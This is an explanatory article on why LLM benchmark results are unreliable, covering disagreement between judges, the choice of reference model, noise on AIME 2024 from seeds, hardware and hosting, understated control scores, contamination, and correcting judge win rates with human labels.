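Switching to another judge had a much larger effect than rerunning the same one. On Arena-Hard, two runs of Gemini typically ordered about 1 of the 45 pairs of models differently, while Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 ordered about 8 differently. On AlpacaEval 2, these two judges ordered only about one pair differently.

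Ayyagari also listed 15 orderings that seemed likely in advance, such as Claude Opus 4.5 beating the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 on Arena-Hard. Most were based on how companies position their own models or on public leaderboards. With Gemini as judge, 12 of the 15 held in all ten runs, but only 8 held in every run with every judge that scored them.

That standard is strict because a single reversal in up to 40 runs counts as a failure. Opus 4.5 does not count as beating Haiku 4.5 because Sonnet 4.5 reversed their order in one run. If we instead take the majority of each judge's runs, 10 of the 15 hold.

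Some of the failures may also reflect wrong assumptions about which model is better. All the judges preferred Qwen3-Next-80B to the larger Qwen3-235B on AlpacaEval 2, even after two corrections for length, so the assumption that the larger model would win was probably wrong. They also preferred Qwen3-235B to Claude Opus 4.5, but Opus's answers were 43% shorter, and the result after correcting for length depended on the judge and the correction method.

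In the most suspicious case, the Gemini judge ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B on Arena-Hard in every run, while all three Claude judges ranked it below Qwen3-235B in every run. Gemini may favour its own answers, but a length limit also cut off about 13% of the Arena-Hard answers, and the judges may have differed in how they treated unfinished answers.

Agreement between judges is evidence that a result doesn't depend on one model's preferences. It can't rule out a bias that all the judges share, but researchers can look for one by checking a sample of verdicts against human labels.

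### Choosing the reference model

When evaluators replace GPT-4, they may also need a new reference model, and this choice can matter as much as the choice of judge. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried 22 reference models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0. They also had each of five judges compare every pair of models directly, about 870,000 comparisons in total, to get a fuller ranking against which to check the rankings from each reference model.

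With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best reference model was Gemma 3 27B, which is in the middle of the ranking. Using it as the reference put about 5 of the 231 pairs of models in a different order from the fuller ranking. The worst reference was o3, the strongest model, with about 21 pairs in a different order. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest, was nearly as bad, with about 20. o3 was the worst reference with all five judges, and with GPT-OSS 120B as the judge, about 39 pairs were in a different order.

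Almost every model gets the same result against a very strong reference model. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat all the other models, so two thirds of the benchmark did not show how those models compared with each other. A very weak reference model has the opposite problem, because nearly every model beats it.

AlpacaEval 2 can have this problem with small models. Suppose the control model beats GPT-4 Turbo on 8% of prompts and the new model beats it on 9%. Ignoring ties, both models lose on at least 83% of the prompts, so the comparison between them depends on at most 17%.

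A study needs more prompts when the two models it compares often get the same verdict. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated that detecting a true 55% preference takes 617 comparisons, counting only prompts on which the verdicts differ. With o3 Mini as the reference model, verdicts differed on about 61% of prompts for an average pair of models, the highest share among the 22 reference models, so a study would need 1,012 prompts. With o3 the share was about 45%, and a study would need 1,372. Arena-Hard v2.0 has fewer prompts than either study would need.

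The importance of the judge and the reference model can be compared by measuring how well the resulting rankings agree with Chatbot Arena. When each judge compared all pairs, the correlation ranged from 0.33 with the worst judge to 0.51 with the best. For a single judge, the correlation differed by between 0.18 and 0.31 between the best and worst reference models.

A leaderboard should therefore use a reference model of middling strength and replace it as the field improves. Evaluators can test candidate reference models with little effort, since ten prompts and a few models were enough to identify the least useful ones. But to test whether a new method beats an older one, Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing the two resulting models directly, so that every verdict is about the difference between them.

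### When preferences go in a circle

A direct comparison also avoids the problem of cycles in a judge's preferences. Ranking models through a reference model assumes that these cycles never occur, but they sometimes do, and no choice of reference can fully solve this problem.

Suppose models X, Y and Z answer the same question. Z's answer is short and correct, Y's is longer with one small mistake, and X's is the longest with two. A judge might prefer a more detailed answer if it has only one more mistake, so it prefers Y to Z and X to Y. But it prefers Z to X, because two more mistakes are too many.

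If this happens often enough, X might beat Y on 60% of prompts, Y might beat Z on 60%, and Z might beat X on 60%. The ranking then depends entirely on the reference model, which scores 50% against itself:

| Reference model | X's win rate | Y's win rate | Z's win rate | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 40% | 60% | Z, X, Y |
| Y | 60% | 50% | 40% | X, Y, Z |
| Z | 40% | 60% | 50% | Y, Z, X |

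Each model comes first once. Rerunning the judge or adding more prompts would not remove the cycle, because the win rates in this example are already exact. A Bradley-Terry fit to all three comparisons would hide the cycle by giving the models equal strengths and predicting a 50% win rate for every pair.

Real rankings are rarely this unstable. Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite evidence of cycles on individual prompts but expect them to matter much less in an average over hundreds of prompts. Their results support this, since with a good reference model, only about 5 of 231 pairs changed order. But a new model and its control are usually close in strength, so a small effect could reverse their order. In the example, Z leads Y by 20 points when X is the reference, yet Y beats Z on 60% of prompts when the judge compares them directly.

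## AIME 2024: reasoning gains measured again

AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, which make up the two papers of that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. In 2025 this question set became a standard test for new ways of training models to reason about mathematics. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark it without a judge, and a guess is almost never right. The questions were also hard enough to distinguish between models that had come close to full marks on GSM8K.

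Automatic marking also makes such problems useful for training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. After OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 appeared, many smaller groups published variants of this method, often for models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

Each question on AIME 2024 is worth 3.3 points, so a rise from 30.0% to 36.7% means two more correct answers. The standard error of a 30% score from a single run is √(0.3 × 0.7/30), or about 8.4 points, which gives a 95% interval from about 14% to 46%.

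### Twenty runs of the same model

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine open models 20 times each, changing only the seed, and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. The upper figure looks too high, because the standard deviation over 30 fixed questions can't exceed √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points, if a model's answers to different questions are independent. The largest standard deviation in their AIME 2024 results is 8.9 points. The 15 points are probably the gap between a model's best and worst runs.

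Even with a standard deviation of only 5 points, two runs of the same model differ by 5.6 points on average, which is about the gain many papers report for a new method.

Averaging over k runs divides the standard deviation by √k. Results from later papers fit this rule well, although the papers tested different models. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) reports standard deviations of 6.0 to 8.0 points on AIME 2024 with one answer per question. Starting from 6.0 points, the rule predicts 2.1 points with eight answers per question, and *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) found 2.0. With 32 answers, the rule predicts 1.1 points, and *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) found 0.7 to 1.2.

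Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs. The papers they checked had used anywhere from one to 64.

Averaging more runs, however, doesn't reduce the error that comes from using only 30 questions. Results from one of the control models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, give an estimate of that error. The model scored 28.7% on average, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. The total variance of a single run's score, including the effect of which questions were chosen, is about 68 (28.7 × 71.3/30). Differences between seeds account for 23 of that (4.8²), and the remaining 45 comes from the choice of questions, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 6.7 points.

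| Runs averaged | Error from seeds | Error from the choice of questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| 64 | 0.6 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

Ten runs therefore give a good estimate of how well a model does on AIME 2024, but a poor one of how it would do on similar competition problems. A paired test can compare two models somewhat more precisely, because questions that are hard for one are often hard for the other.

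The choice of questions causes the larger error, and adding questions reduces it. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) combines four years of AIME exams into 120 problems, which halves that error. Even on this larger set, one unchanged base model scored from about 8.2% to 10.3% in different runs.

### Temperature, hardware and serving

Temperature controls how often a model picks a less probable token. When Hochlehnert and colleagues varied it from 0 to 1, the average accuracy of some models changed by up to 15 points. Varying top_p, a setting that excludes the least probable tokens, changed accuracy by up to 8 points. Higher temperatures tended to give better scores but more variation between runs.

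They recommend finding the best temperature for each model, since a setting that suits the new model may not suit the control. But when researchers pick the best of 11 temperatures using the test itself, the top score is partly due to luck, as it is when they pick the best of several variants on Chatbot Arena. With a standard error of 1.5 points per average, luck would raise the highest average by about 2.4 points if all 11 temperatures were equally good. This matters most if the researchers tune the new model's temperature and leave the control at its default.

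A temperature of zero doesn't solve the problem. The section on GPT-4's retirement described judges that changed their verdicts at temperature zero, probably because of rounding. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested this cause directly. They ran models at temperature zero on two types of GPU, with two or four GPUs and three batch sizes, which makes 12 combinations. These are the standard deviations of accuracy across the 12, in points:

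| Model | Test | 16-bit numbers (BF16) | 32-bit numbers (FP32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2024 | 9.15 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH500 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 1.71 | 0 |

BF16, the usual format, keeps only 7 bits for the fractional part of a number. In one example, the model gave "have" a probability of 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so close that rounding can determine which word it picks. A reasoning model writes thousands of tokens after such a near-tie, so two runs can end with different answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct writes much shorter answers, so this has fewer chances to happen.

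For the reasoning model, a single run at temperature zero was therefore about as noisy as a random sample, even though it looks like a fixed result. Yuan and colleagues suggest either averaging several runs at a normal temperature or calculating in FP32. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes another fix, which stops batch size from affecting the order of additions. This fix slows matrix multiplication by about 20%, and results can still differ between types of GPU.

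Hardware can affect a model's score even when the score is averaged over repeated runs. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters, and on AIME 2024 the averages differed by up to 8 points for an Open-RS model and 6 points for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Some of this spread is noise, since five averages of ten runs each would typically span about 4 points even on identical hardware. Switching between two evaluation harnesses left one model at 26.6% and moved another from 22.2% to 17.7%, but with only three runs each, the drop could also be chance.

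Companies that host a model for others can introduce much larger errors. Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b 32 times on AIME 2025 through each of several hosts (Willison, 2025, *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*). The median score was 93.3% at six of them, 80.0% at Microsoft Azure and 36.7% at CompactifAI, which sells compressed versions of models. Azure's software had ignored the request for high reasoning effort and used medium. After a fix, Azure's score rose to 93.3%. A researcher who had tested a control model on Azure before the fix and a new model elsewhere could have reported a 13-point gain that came entirely from this setting.

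### Which gains survived a common setup

Hochlehnert and colleagues then tested published models with the same hardware and harness. They used ten runs on the two AIME tests and three on MATH500, and tuned temperature and similar settings for each method. The table shows some of their results, with the standard deviation between runs after each AIME score. RL stands for reinforcement learning and SFT for supervised fine-tuning.

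| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B (control)** | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS1 (RL) | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 85.1 |
| STILL-3 (RL) | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 86.6 |
| FastCuRL (RL) | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR (RL) | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B (control)** | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 8.7 ± 3.9 | 64.3 |
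| LIMR (RL) | 30.7 ± 3.2 | 7.8 ± 3.3 | 76.5 |
| Oat-Zero (RL) | 28.0 ± 3.1 | 8.8 ± 2.5 | 79.4 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (control)** | 12.3 ± 3.2 | 7.3 ± 3.4 | 77.1 |
| OpenThinker (SFT) | 30.5 ± 6.2 | 26.0 ± 4.4 | 88.3 |
| OpenThinker2 (SFT) | 53.0 ± 4.6 | 41.0 ± 5.0 | 81.6 |

The developers of Open-RS had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests. On the common setup, Open-RS1 was 0.2 points ahead of its control on AIME 2024. The standard error of a gap between two ten-run averages is

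√((s₁² + s₂²)/10)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations between runs. For Open-RS1 this is 2.4 points, so a true gain of 10 points on these questions is very unlikely. The original evaluation had averaged 32 answers per question, so bad luck with seeds is not a good explanation for the difference. The setup or the control score is more likely to blame.

Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only DeepScaleR clearly improved on the DeepSeek control across the tests, and that the gains of recent methods fall within the spread of the control's own runs. That comparison is too strict because it sets an average over ten runs against the spread of single runs, which is about three times as wide as the spread of such averages. By the formula above, the gains on AIME 2024 are 8.3 points (3.2 standard errors) for DeepScaleR, 7.6 points (3.7) for FastCuRL and 6.0 points (2.6) for STILL-3.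 STILL-3's gain is weaker evidence than a gap of 2.6 standard errors would usually be, because with this many models and tests a few large gaps will turn up by chance.

Some methods that improved scores on AIME 2024 barely improved them, or made them worse, on AIME 2025. LIMR gained 10.0 points on the 2024 exam but lost 0.9 on the 2025 exam, and Oat-Zero gained 7.3 points in 2024 but only 0.1 in 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, meaning that the training improves performance on particular tests more than mathematical ability in general. AIME 2025 is also harder for these models, which could hide a small improvement. But gains from reinforcement learning don't always fail to carry over. DeepScaleR gained about 8 points on both exams, and FastCuRL gained more than half as much on AIME 2025 as on AIME 2024.

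Supervised fine-tuning did better. OpenThinker, which was trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, gained more than 18 points on both exams, far more than the variation between random seeds. The comparison between training methods isn't quite fair, because the fine-tuned models could copy a much stronger model. Judging by AIME alone is also risky, since OpenThinker2 scored 22.5 points higher than OpenThinker on AIME 2024 but 6.7 points lower on MATH500.

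### When the control score is too low

A gain is the difference between two scores, so an error that lowers the control score raises the gain by the same amount. In the 2025 post *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the control scores in seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning. Most of the papers reported control scores well below those from the model's developer or from Hochlehnert and colleagues. In quite a few cases, the model scored lower after training than the control did in a proper evaluation.

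*Spurious Rewards*, by Shao and colleagues, was the most surprising of the seven papers. It reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained with random rewards, compared with 28.8 points when correct answers were rewarded. According to Graphcore Research's summary, also titled *Spurious Rewards*, the model's score before training was 49.4% in the paper but 64.3% when measured again. Another of the seven papers described training the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem. The reported score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, according to Baobao Algorithm Notes in *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 51.7% before training.

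| Training, tested on MATH-500 | Control, reported | Control, re-measured | After training, reported | Reported gain | Gain over re-measured control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, correct answers rewarded | 49.4 | 64.3 | 78.2 | 28.8 | 13.9 |
| 7B, random rewards | 49.4 | 64.3 | 70.8 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| 7B, format rewarded | 49.4 | 64.3 | 65.8 | 16.4 | 1.5 |
| 1.5B, one training problem | 36.0 | 51.7 | 73.6 | 37.6 | 21.9 |

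The main weakness of the post's argument is that the last column mixes two setups. A better evaluation might have raised the trained models' scores too, and the true gains would then be larger than the column shows. Testing this means running both models through the same harness, which requires the trained weights. Chandak and colleagues therefore ask researchers to publish their weights and every answer behind a reported score.

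Hochlehnert and colleagues provide a check on the gain from correct rewards. They ran the 7-billion-parameter control and three versions trained with reinforcement learning, and found gains of 12 to 15 points on MATH500. That is close to the 13.9 points in the table, so about half of the reported 28.8-point gain looks real, though the methods were not identical.

A control score can understate how well a model reasons. A base model may not have learned to put its final answer where the harness looks for it, may run out of tokens before it finishes, or may do badly at the chosen temperature. Training can fix the format within a few steps, and the score jumps even if the model reasons no better. Changing the prompt can do the same without any training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that one deliberately odd prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over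 the default prompt, nearly as much as the random rewards had.

Chandak and colleagues argue that a training result is no evidence of new reasoning ability if the control can get the same score with a better prompt or temperature. They don't claim that the training methods are useless.

### Questions the model had already seen

Random rewards helped Qwen2.5 but did little for models such as Llama. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (*Reasoning or Memorization?*, 2025) suspected contamination, so they gave models only the beginning of each test question and checked whether the models could write the rest word for word.

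In one case, Qwen2.5-7B saw the first 40% of a question about powers of 2. It completed the question exactly, then solved it correctly. Llama 3.1 8B made up a different ending. The table shows how often each model completed the question exactly:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 60% shown | Llama 3.1 8B, 60% shown | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 80% shown | Llama 3.1 8B, 80% shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% | 65.8% | 17.8% |
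| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% | 56.7% | 13.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

A model can sometimes guess a short or standard ending from 80% of the question, so the 60% columns are better evidence. With 60% shown, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 6 of the 30 questions from AIME 2024 and none from AIME 2025, which took place after the model's release. Some memory of the 2024 questions might also explain why LIMR and Oat-Zero, both trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, improved on AIME 2024 but not on AIME 2025.

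Qwen2.5-Math-7B seems to recall the answers to MATH-500 as well as the questions. When it saw only 60% of each question, it still gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of them, compared with 2.4% for Llama. In the same test on LiveMathBench, Qwen answered 2.0% correctly.

Wu and colleagues then needed problems that no model could have seen. They wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions from random numbers, fractions, squares and cubes, with 1 to 20 steps. The answers often have many decimal places, so a model would almost never earn a reward for an exact match. They gave partial credit instead. If a is the model's answer and b is the correct one, then

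reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b|/(|b| + ε), 1)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 100, an answer of 99.5 earns about 0.75 and an answer of 90 earns 0.45.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of these problems and tested it on 300 others, once with five-step problems and once with ten-step ones. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the untrained model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step problems, probably because the model learned the format, and these gains faded on ten-step problems. Rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

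Random rewards can affect a model because the usual training method, GRPO, limits how far it changes a token's probability in one step, typically to within 20% of the old value. Under random rewards, increases and decreases roughly cancel out, except at these limits. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and their effects balance. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit has an effect, and it favours increases. Training therefore makes likely tokens even likelier. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues saw the same drift in a much simpler problem with two equally good choices, where GRPO came to favour whichever choice had been more likely at the start.

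If a model has memorized an answer, the answer's tokens are already likely, so random rewards can lead the model to produce it. Wu and colleagues and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) both favour this explanation. Shao and colleagues argue instead that the training strengthens Qwen's useful habit of writing out code as it reasons. The two explanations are compatible, because the same drift would strengthen a habit or a memory. The arithmetic experiment can't fully separate them, since it changed the problem type and the reward formula along with the contamination. Either way, the gain from random rewards on MATH-500 is poor evidence that the model learned to solve new problems.

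### GSM1k, an earlier remade test

Another way to look for contamination is to write a new version of an old test. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, paid people to write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from language models.

A lower score on a new test might only mean the test is harder, so the team matched GSM1k to GSM8K in the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. Then they gave people sets of five problems and asked them to find the one from GSM1k. People chose correctly 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, other volunteers solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so the new test was apparently no harder.

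Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families dropped most consistently, while the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude, did about equally well on both tests. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K also tended to drop more, but this explained only about a third of the variation.

Even the affected models could solve new problems. Contamination had inflated Phi-2's score but did not account for most of it. Although its score dropped by 6 points on GSM1k, Phi-2 still solved more than half of the problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, a model over 25 times its size.

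More recent work is cautious about what causes the gap between the tests. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that it could also come from imperfect matching, or from models getting used to GSM8K's style without memorizing any questions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that the results don't separate contamination from other explanations. The strongest models' good scores do make it unlikely that GSM1k is much harder overall, but those scores were too close to full marks to reveal a small difference.

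Newer small models still show signs of having been trained on GSM8K. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested four of them by checking whether other questions from the benchmark make a question's text easier or harder to predict. They usually make it easier when the model wasn't trained on the material. On GSM8K, they made it harder for 21% to 78% of the questions, depending on the model, which suggests memorization. The figure fell to 0% for every model when the researchers kept the problems but gave the arithmetic operators new meanings.

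The paper goes too far in treating memorization as the only remaining explanation for this difference. A model that has never seen the new operators has much more to learn from examples, which could partly explain the drop to 0%.

### Gains that held up

Some recent papers report gains too large and consistent to attribute to random seeds. *TGRL* (2026) sampled 16 answers per question and repeated the whole evaluation with five seeds. Its method beat ordinary GRPO by 3.0 to 6.9 points on the AIME tests, more than the standard deviations between repeats.

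Repeating an evaluation doesn't measure the effect of luck in training, because a second training run produces a different model. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) therefore trained each version three times. On AIME 2024, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 8.9% with GRPO and 15.6% with the new method. That is 8 and 14 correct answers out of 90, so AIME alone would be weak evidence. The gain is more convincing because scores also rose on GSM8K and a 40-question competition test, with little or no overlap between the two methods' runs, and because a 7-billion-parameter model improved on both AIME exams.

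Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the strongest answer to the worries about contamination and output format in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*. They trained Qwen3-4B on computer-generated logic puzzles with invented words, so the training data contained no competition mathematics. In each puzzle, the model had to work out which of four statements follows from a list of facts. They tested the model on six mathematics benchmarks and two science benchmarks, having it answer each question eight times.

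They also repeated the reinforcement learning with the same puzzles and number of steps but different rewards. One version got random rewards, and another got a reward whenever the answer was in the right format, even if it was wrong. A third model learned by supervised fine-tuning on worked proofs. All scores are percentages:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | Average of eight tests |
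|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 21.7 | 20.0 | 83.9 | 49.4 |
| Random rewards | 20.8 | 17.5 | 83.5 | 48.1 |
| Format rewarded | 21.3 | 22.5 | 83.7 | 49.4 |
| Correct answers rewarded | 35.0 | 25.0 | 88.2 | 55.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on proofs | 2.5 | 0.4 | 57.7 | 24.1 |

Only the correct rewards helped, raising the average by 6.3 points and improving scores on all eight tests. Wu and colleagues found signs of memorization in Qwen3 too, so the control model may have memorized some test questions. But if training had only made the model recall memorized answers or taught it a better format, the random or format rewards should also have raised the scores. Random rewards lowered the average by 1.3 points, and format rewards lowered it by 0.03.

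The 5-point rise on AIME 2025 is uncertain by itself, because each score has a sampling error of around 2 points and the format rewards produced a rise half as large. The 13.3-point rise on AIME 2024 is much harder to explain by chance. With more difficult puzzles, the average gain grew to 10.7 points, and the larger Qwen3-8B gained 9.6.

Supervised fine-tuning generalized best in the tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, but here it halved the average score. The fine-tuned model had learned its task, since it solved 97% of new logic puzzles, compared with 90% for the model trained with correct rewards. The training data probably explains why the two results differ. OpenThinker was trained on long mathematical solutions written by a stronger model, while Qwen3-4B was trained on short, formulaic proofs and seems to have stopped reasoning at length on other tasks.

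## Human labels: estimating the true win rate behind a judge's verdicts

A judge's win rate is usually a stand-in for another number, the share of prompts on which people would prefer the new model's answer. Human labels on a small part of the prompts can show how far apart the two are. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, tested several ways of using such labels on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where visitors had already voted. Claude Opus 4 was one of the two models every time:

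| Opponent | Comparisons | Claude's win rate with voters |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 493 | 52.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 414 | 49.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 494 | 45.1% |

GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged the same answers. The researchers then pretended to know the votes for only a random 10% of the comparisons, which came to 41 to 49 per pair of models. They repeated this with 1,000 random splits.

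Without any correction, the 90% interval around the judge's win rate missed the voters' win rate in all 1,000 splits for three of the six combinations: both judges on Qwen3-235B, and GPT-4o-mini on Gemini 2.5 Pro. With GPT-5.2 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the interval nearly always contained the voters' win rate. Such all-or-nothing results are unsurprising because the splits share most of their data, so the judge's win rate hardly changes between them. Where the interval missed every time, the judge's win rate was off by more than about 4 percentage points, nearly the difference between a 55% win rate and an even match.

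### Sensitivity and specificity

A judge can err against the new model or in its favor. Its sensitivity is how often it picks the new model's answer when people prefer that answer, and its specificity is how often it picks the other answer when people prefer that one.

Suppose people prefer the new model on 500 of 1,000 prompts, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.7. The judge gives the new model 400 of the 500 wins it deserves and 150 that it doesn't, which makes 55%. In general,

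judged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and comes from medical screening:

true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.55 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.8 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.25/0.5, or 50%.

The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to people's preferences. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, a true win rate of 50% is still measured as 50%, and all others shrink towards 50%. The extra 5 points in the example arise because the judge is biased towards the new model.

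In the Chatbot Arena data, GPT-4o-mini had a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.44 when it compared Claude with Qwen3-235B. These values would turn the voters' 45% win rate into about 62%, so the judge would put the wrong model ahead. But each value was estimated from only about 25 labels, so its standard error is around 10 points. The correction divides by a J of 0.14, which multiplies any error by about seven. Across the six combinations, the corrected intervals were 76 to 96 points wide on average, so they ruled out few possible win rates.

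The correction can do worse than ignoring the judge even when the judge is better. With unlimited verdicts from the judge in the example and 200 human labels, half of each kind, the corrected 95% interval runs from about 38% to 62%. Without the judge, counting 200 human labels from a random sample of prompts gives an interval of 43% to 57%.

The method is attractive because researchers can reuse the labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* because it stays unbiased when the new answers contain a different mix of good and bad ones, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

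### When the new model changes the judge's errors

A new training method can break that condition. Suppose people prefer the old model to a reference model half the time, and the judge from the example gives it a 55% win rate. The new model is no better, but its confident, well-formatted style lowers the judge's specificity from 0.7 to 0.6. In 1,000 comparisons, the judge now gives the new model 400 wins that people agree with and 200 that they don't, for a win rate of 60%. The paper then reports a 5-point gain even though people see no improvement.

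Correcting with the old error rates makes this worse. The new model's corrected win rate becomes (0.60 + 0.7 − 1)/0.5 = 60%, while the old model's is 50%, so the false gain doubles to 10 points. With the correct specificity of 0.6, the new model's rate is (0.60 + 0.6 − 1)/0.4 = 50%.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), which studies successive versions of AI agents, separates the two effects. Rearranged, its formula is

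judged gain = J × true gain + shift from changed errors

With a J of 0.5, a true gain of 2 points adds 1 point to the judged gain, while the change of style in the example adds 5. When two models are close, a change of style can easily account for more of the judged gain than the true improvement does. By contrast, a judge whose error rates stay the same understates every gain.

Correcting a judge's verdicts with one set of error rates for both models can make the estimate worse. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judges mark answers to MMLU-Pro questions as right or wrong, then compared the results with the answer key. On biology, the key showed Gemma 3 12B to be 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Under Mistral Large's verdicts, Gemma appeared 12.7 points less accurate. A Rogan-Gladen correction with shared error rates widened that deficit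 to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3. The judge's J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, so one set of rates could not fit both.

On mathematics, the two values of J were close enough that the difference could be chance, and the models were nearly tied, with Gemma 0.3 points ahead. The judge still put Gemma 4.6 points behind, and the shared correction widened that gap to 8.9 points. Similar error rates are therefore reassuring only when the gap between the models is fairly large.

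Researchers do apply error rates measured on one kind of material to another. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a classifier decided whether pairs of comments from scientific reviews were similar. Its sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968, both measured on a sample built around AI reviews. The paper also applies these rates to pairs of human comments, and says that nobody has tested whether they are accurate for those pairs.

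To check a claimed gain, people need to label some answers from both the new model and the old one. If the judge compares the two models directly, a random sample of labelled pairs covers both models and measures the judge's bias between them.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses such a sample without estimating sensitivity or specificity:

1. The judge compares the two models' answers on every prompt.
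2. People label a random sample of the prompts.
3. On that sample, the researchers subtract the judge's win rate from the people's.
4. They add the difference to the judge's win rate on the remaining prompts.

Suppose the judge prefers the new model on 60% of 2,000 prompts. On another 200 prompts, chosen at random, people prefer it 49% of the time and the judge 58%. The judge's rate is 9 points higher than people's on those 200, so we subtract 9 points from 60% and estimate the true win rate at 51%.

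The estimate is right on average, whatever the judge's errors, because the labelled prompts are a random sample. If the researchers label only prompts that look interesting or easy to decide, the estimate may be biased.

Whether PPI saves labels depends on how often the judge agrees with people. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores 0, people's labels in an even match have a variance of 0.25. The difference between a person's label and the judge's verdict is 0 when they agree and 1 or −1 when they don't. If the judge errs equally often in both directions, the variance of this difference equals the share of disagreements. PPI saves labels only when that variance is below 0.25, so the judge must agree with people more than 75% of the time.

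A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they correlate weakly with the labels. If ρ is that correlation, the number of labels needed falls to at best 1 − ρ² of the original number. The table shows how many labels give the same precision as 1,000 labels without a judge, for an even match, balanced errors and unlimited verdicts:

| Judge's agreement with people | PPI | PPI++ |
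|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1,400 | 910 |
| 75% | 1,000 | 750 |
| 85% | 600 | 510 |
| 95% | 200 | 190 |

Don-Yehiya and colleagues put the number of comparisons needed to detect a true 55% preference at 617. With a judge that agrees with human labels 85% of the time, about 315 human labels would be enough, which could save a small research group a good deal of money.

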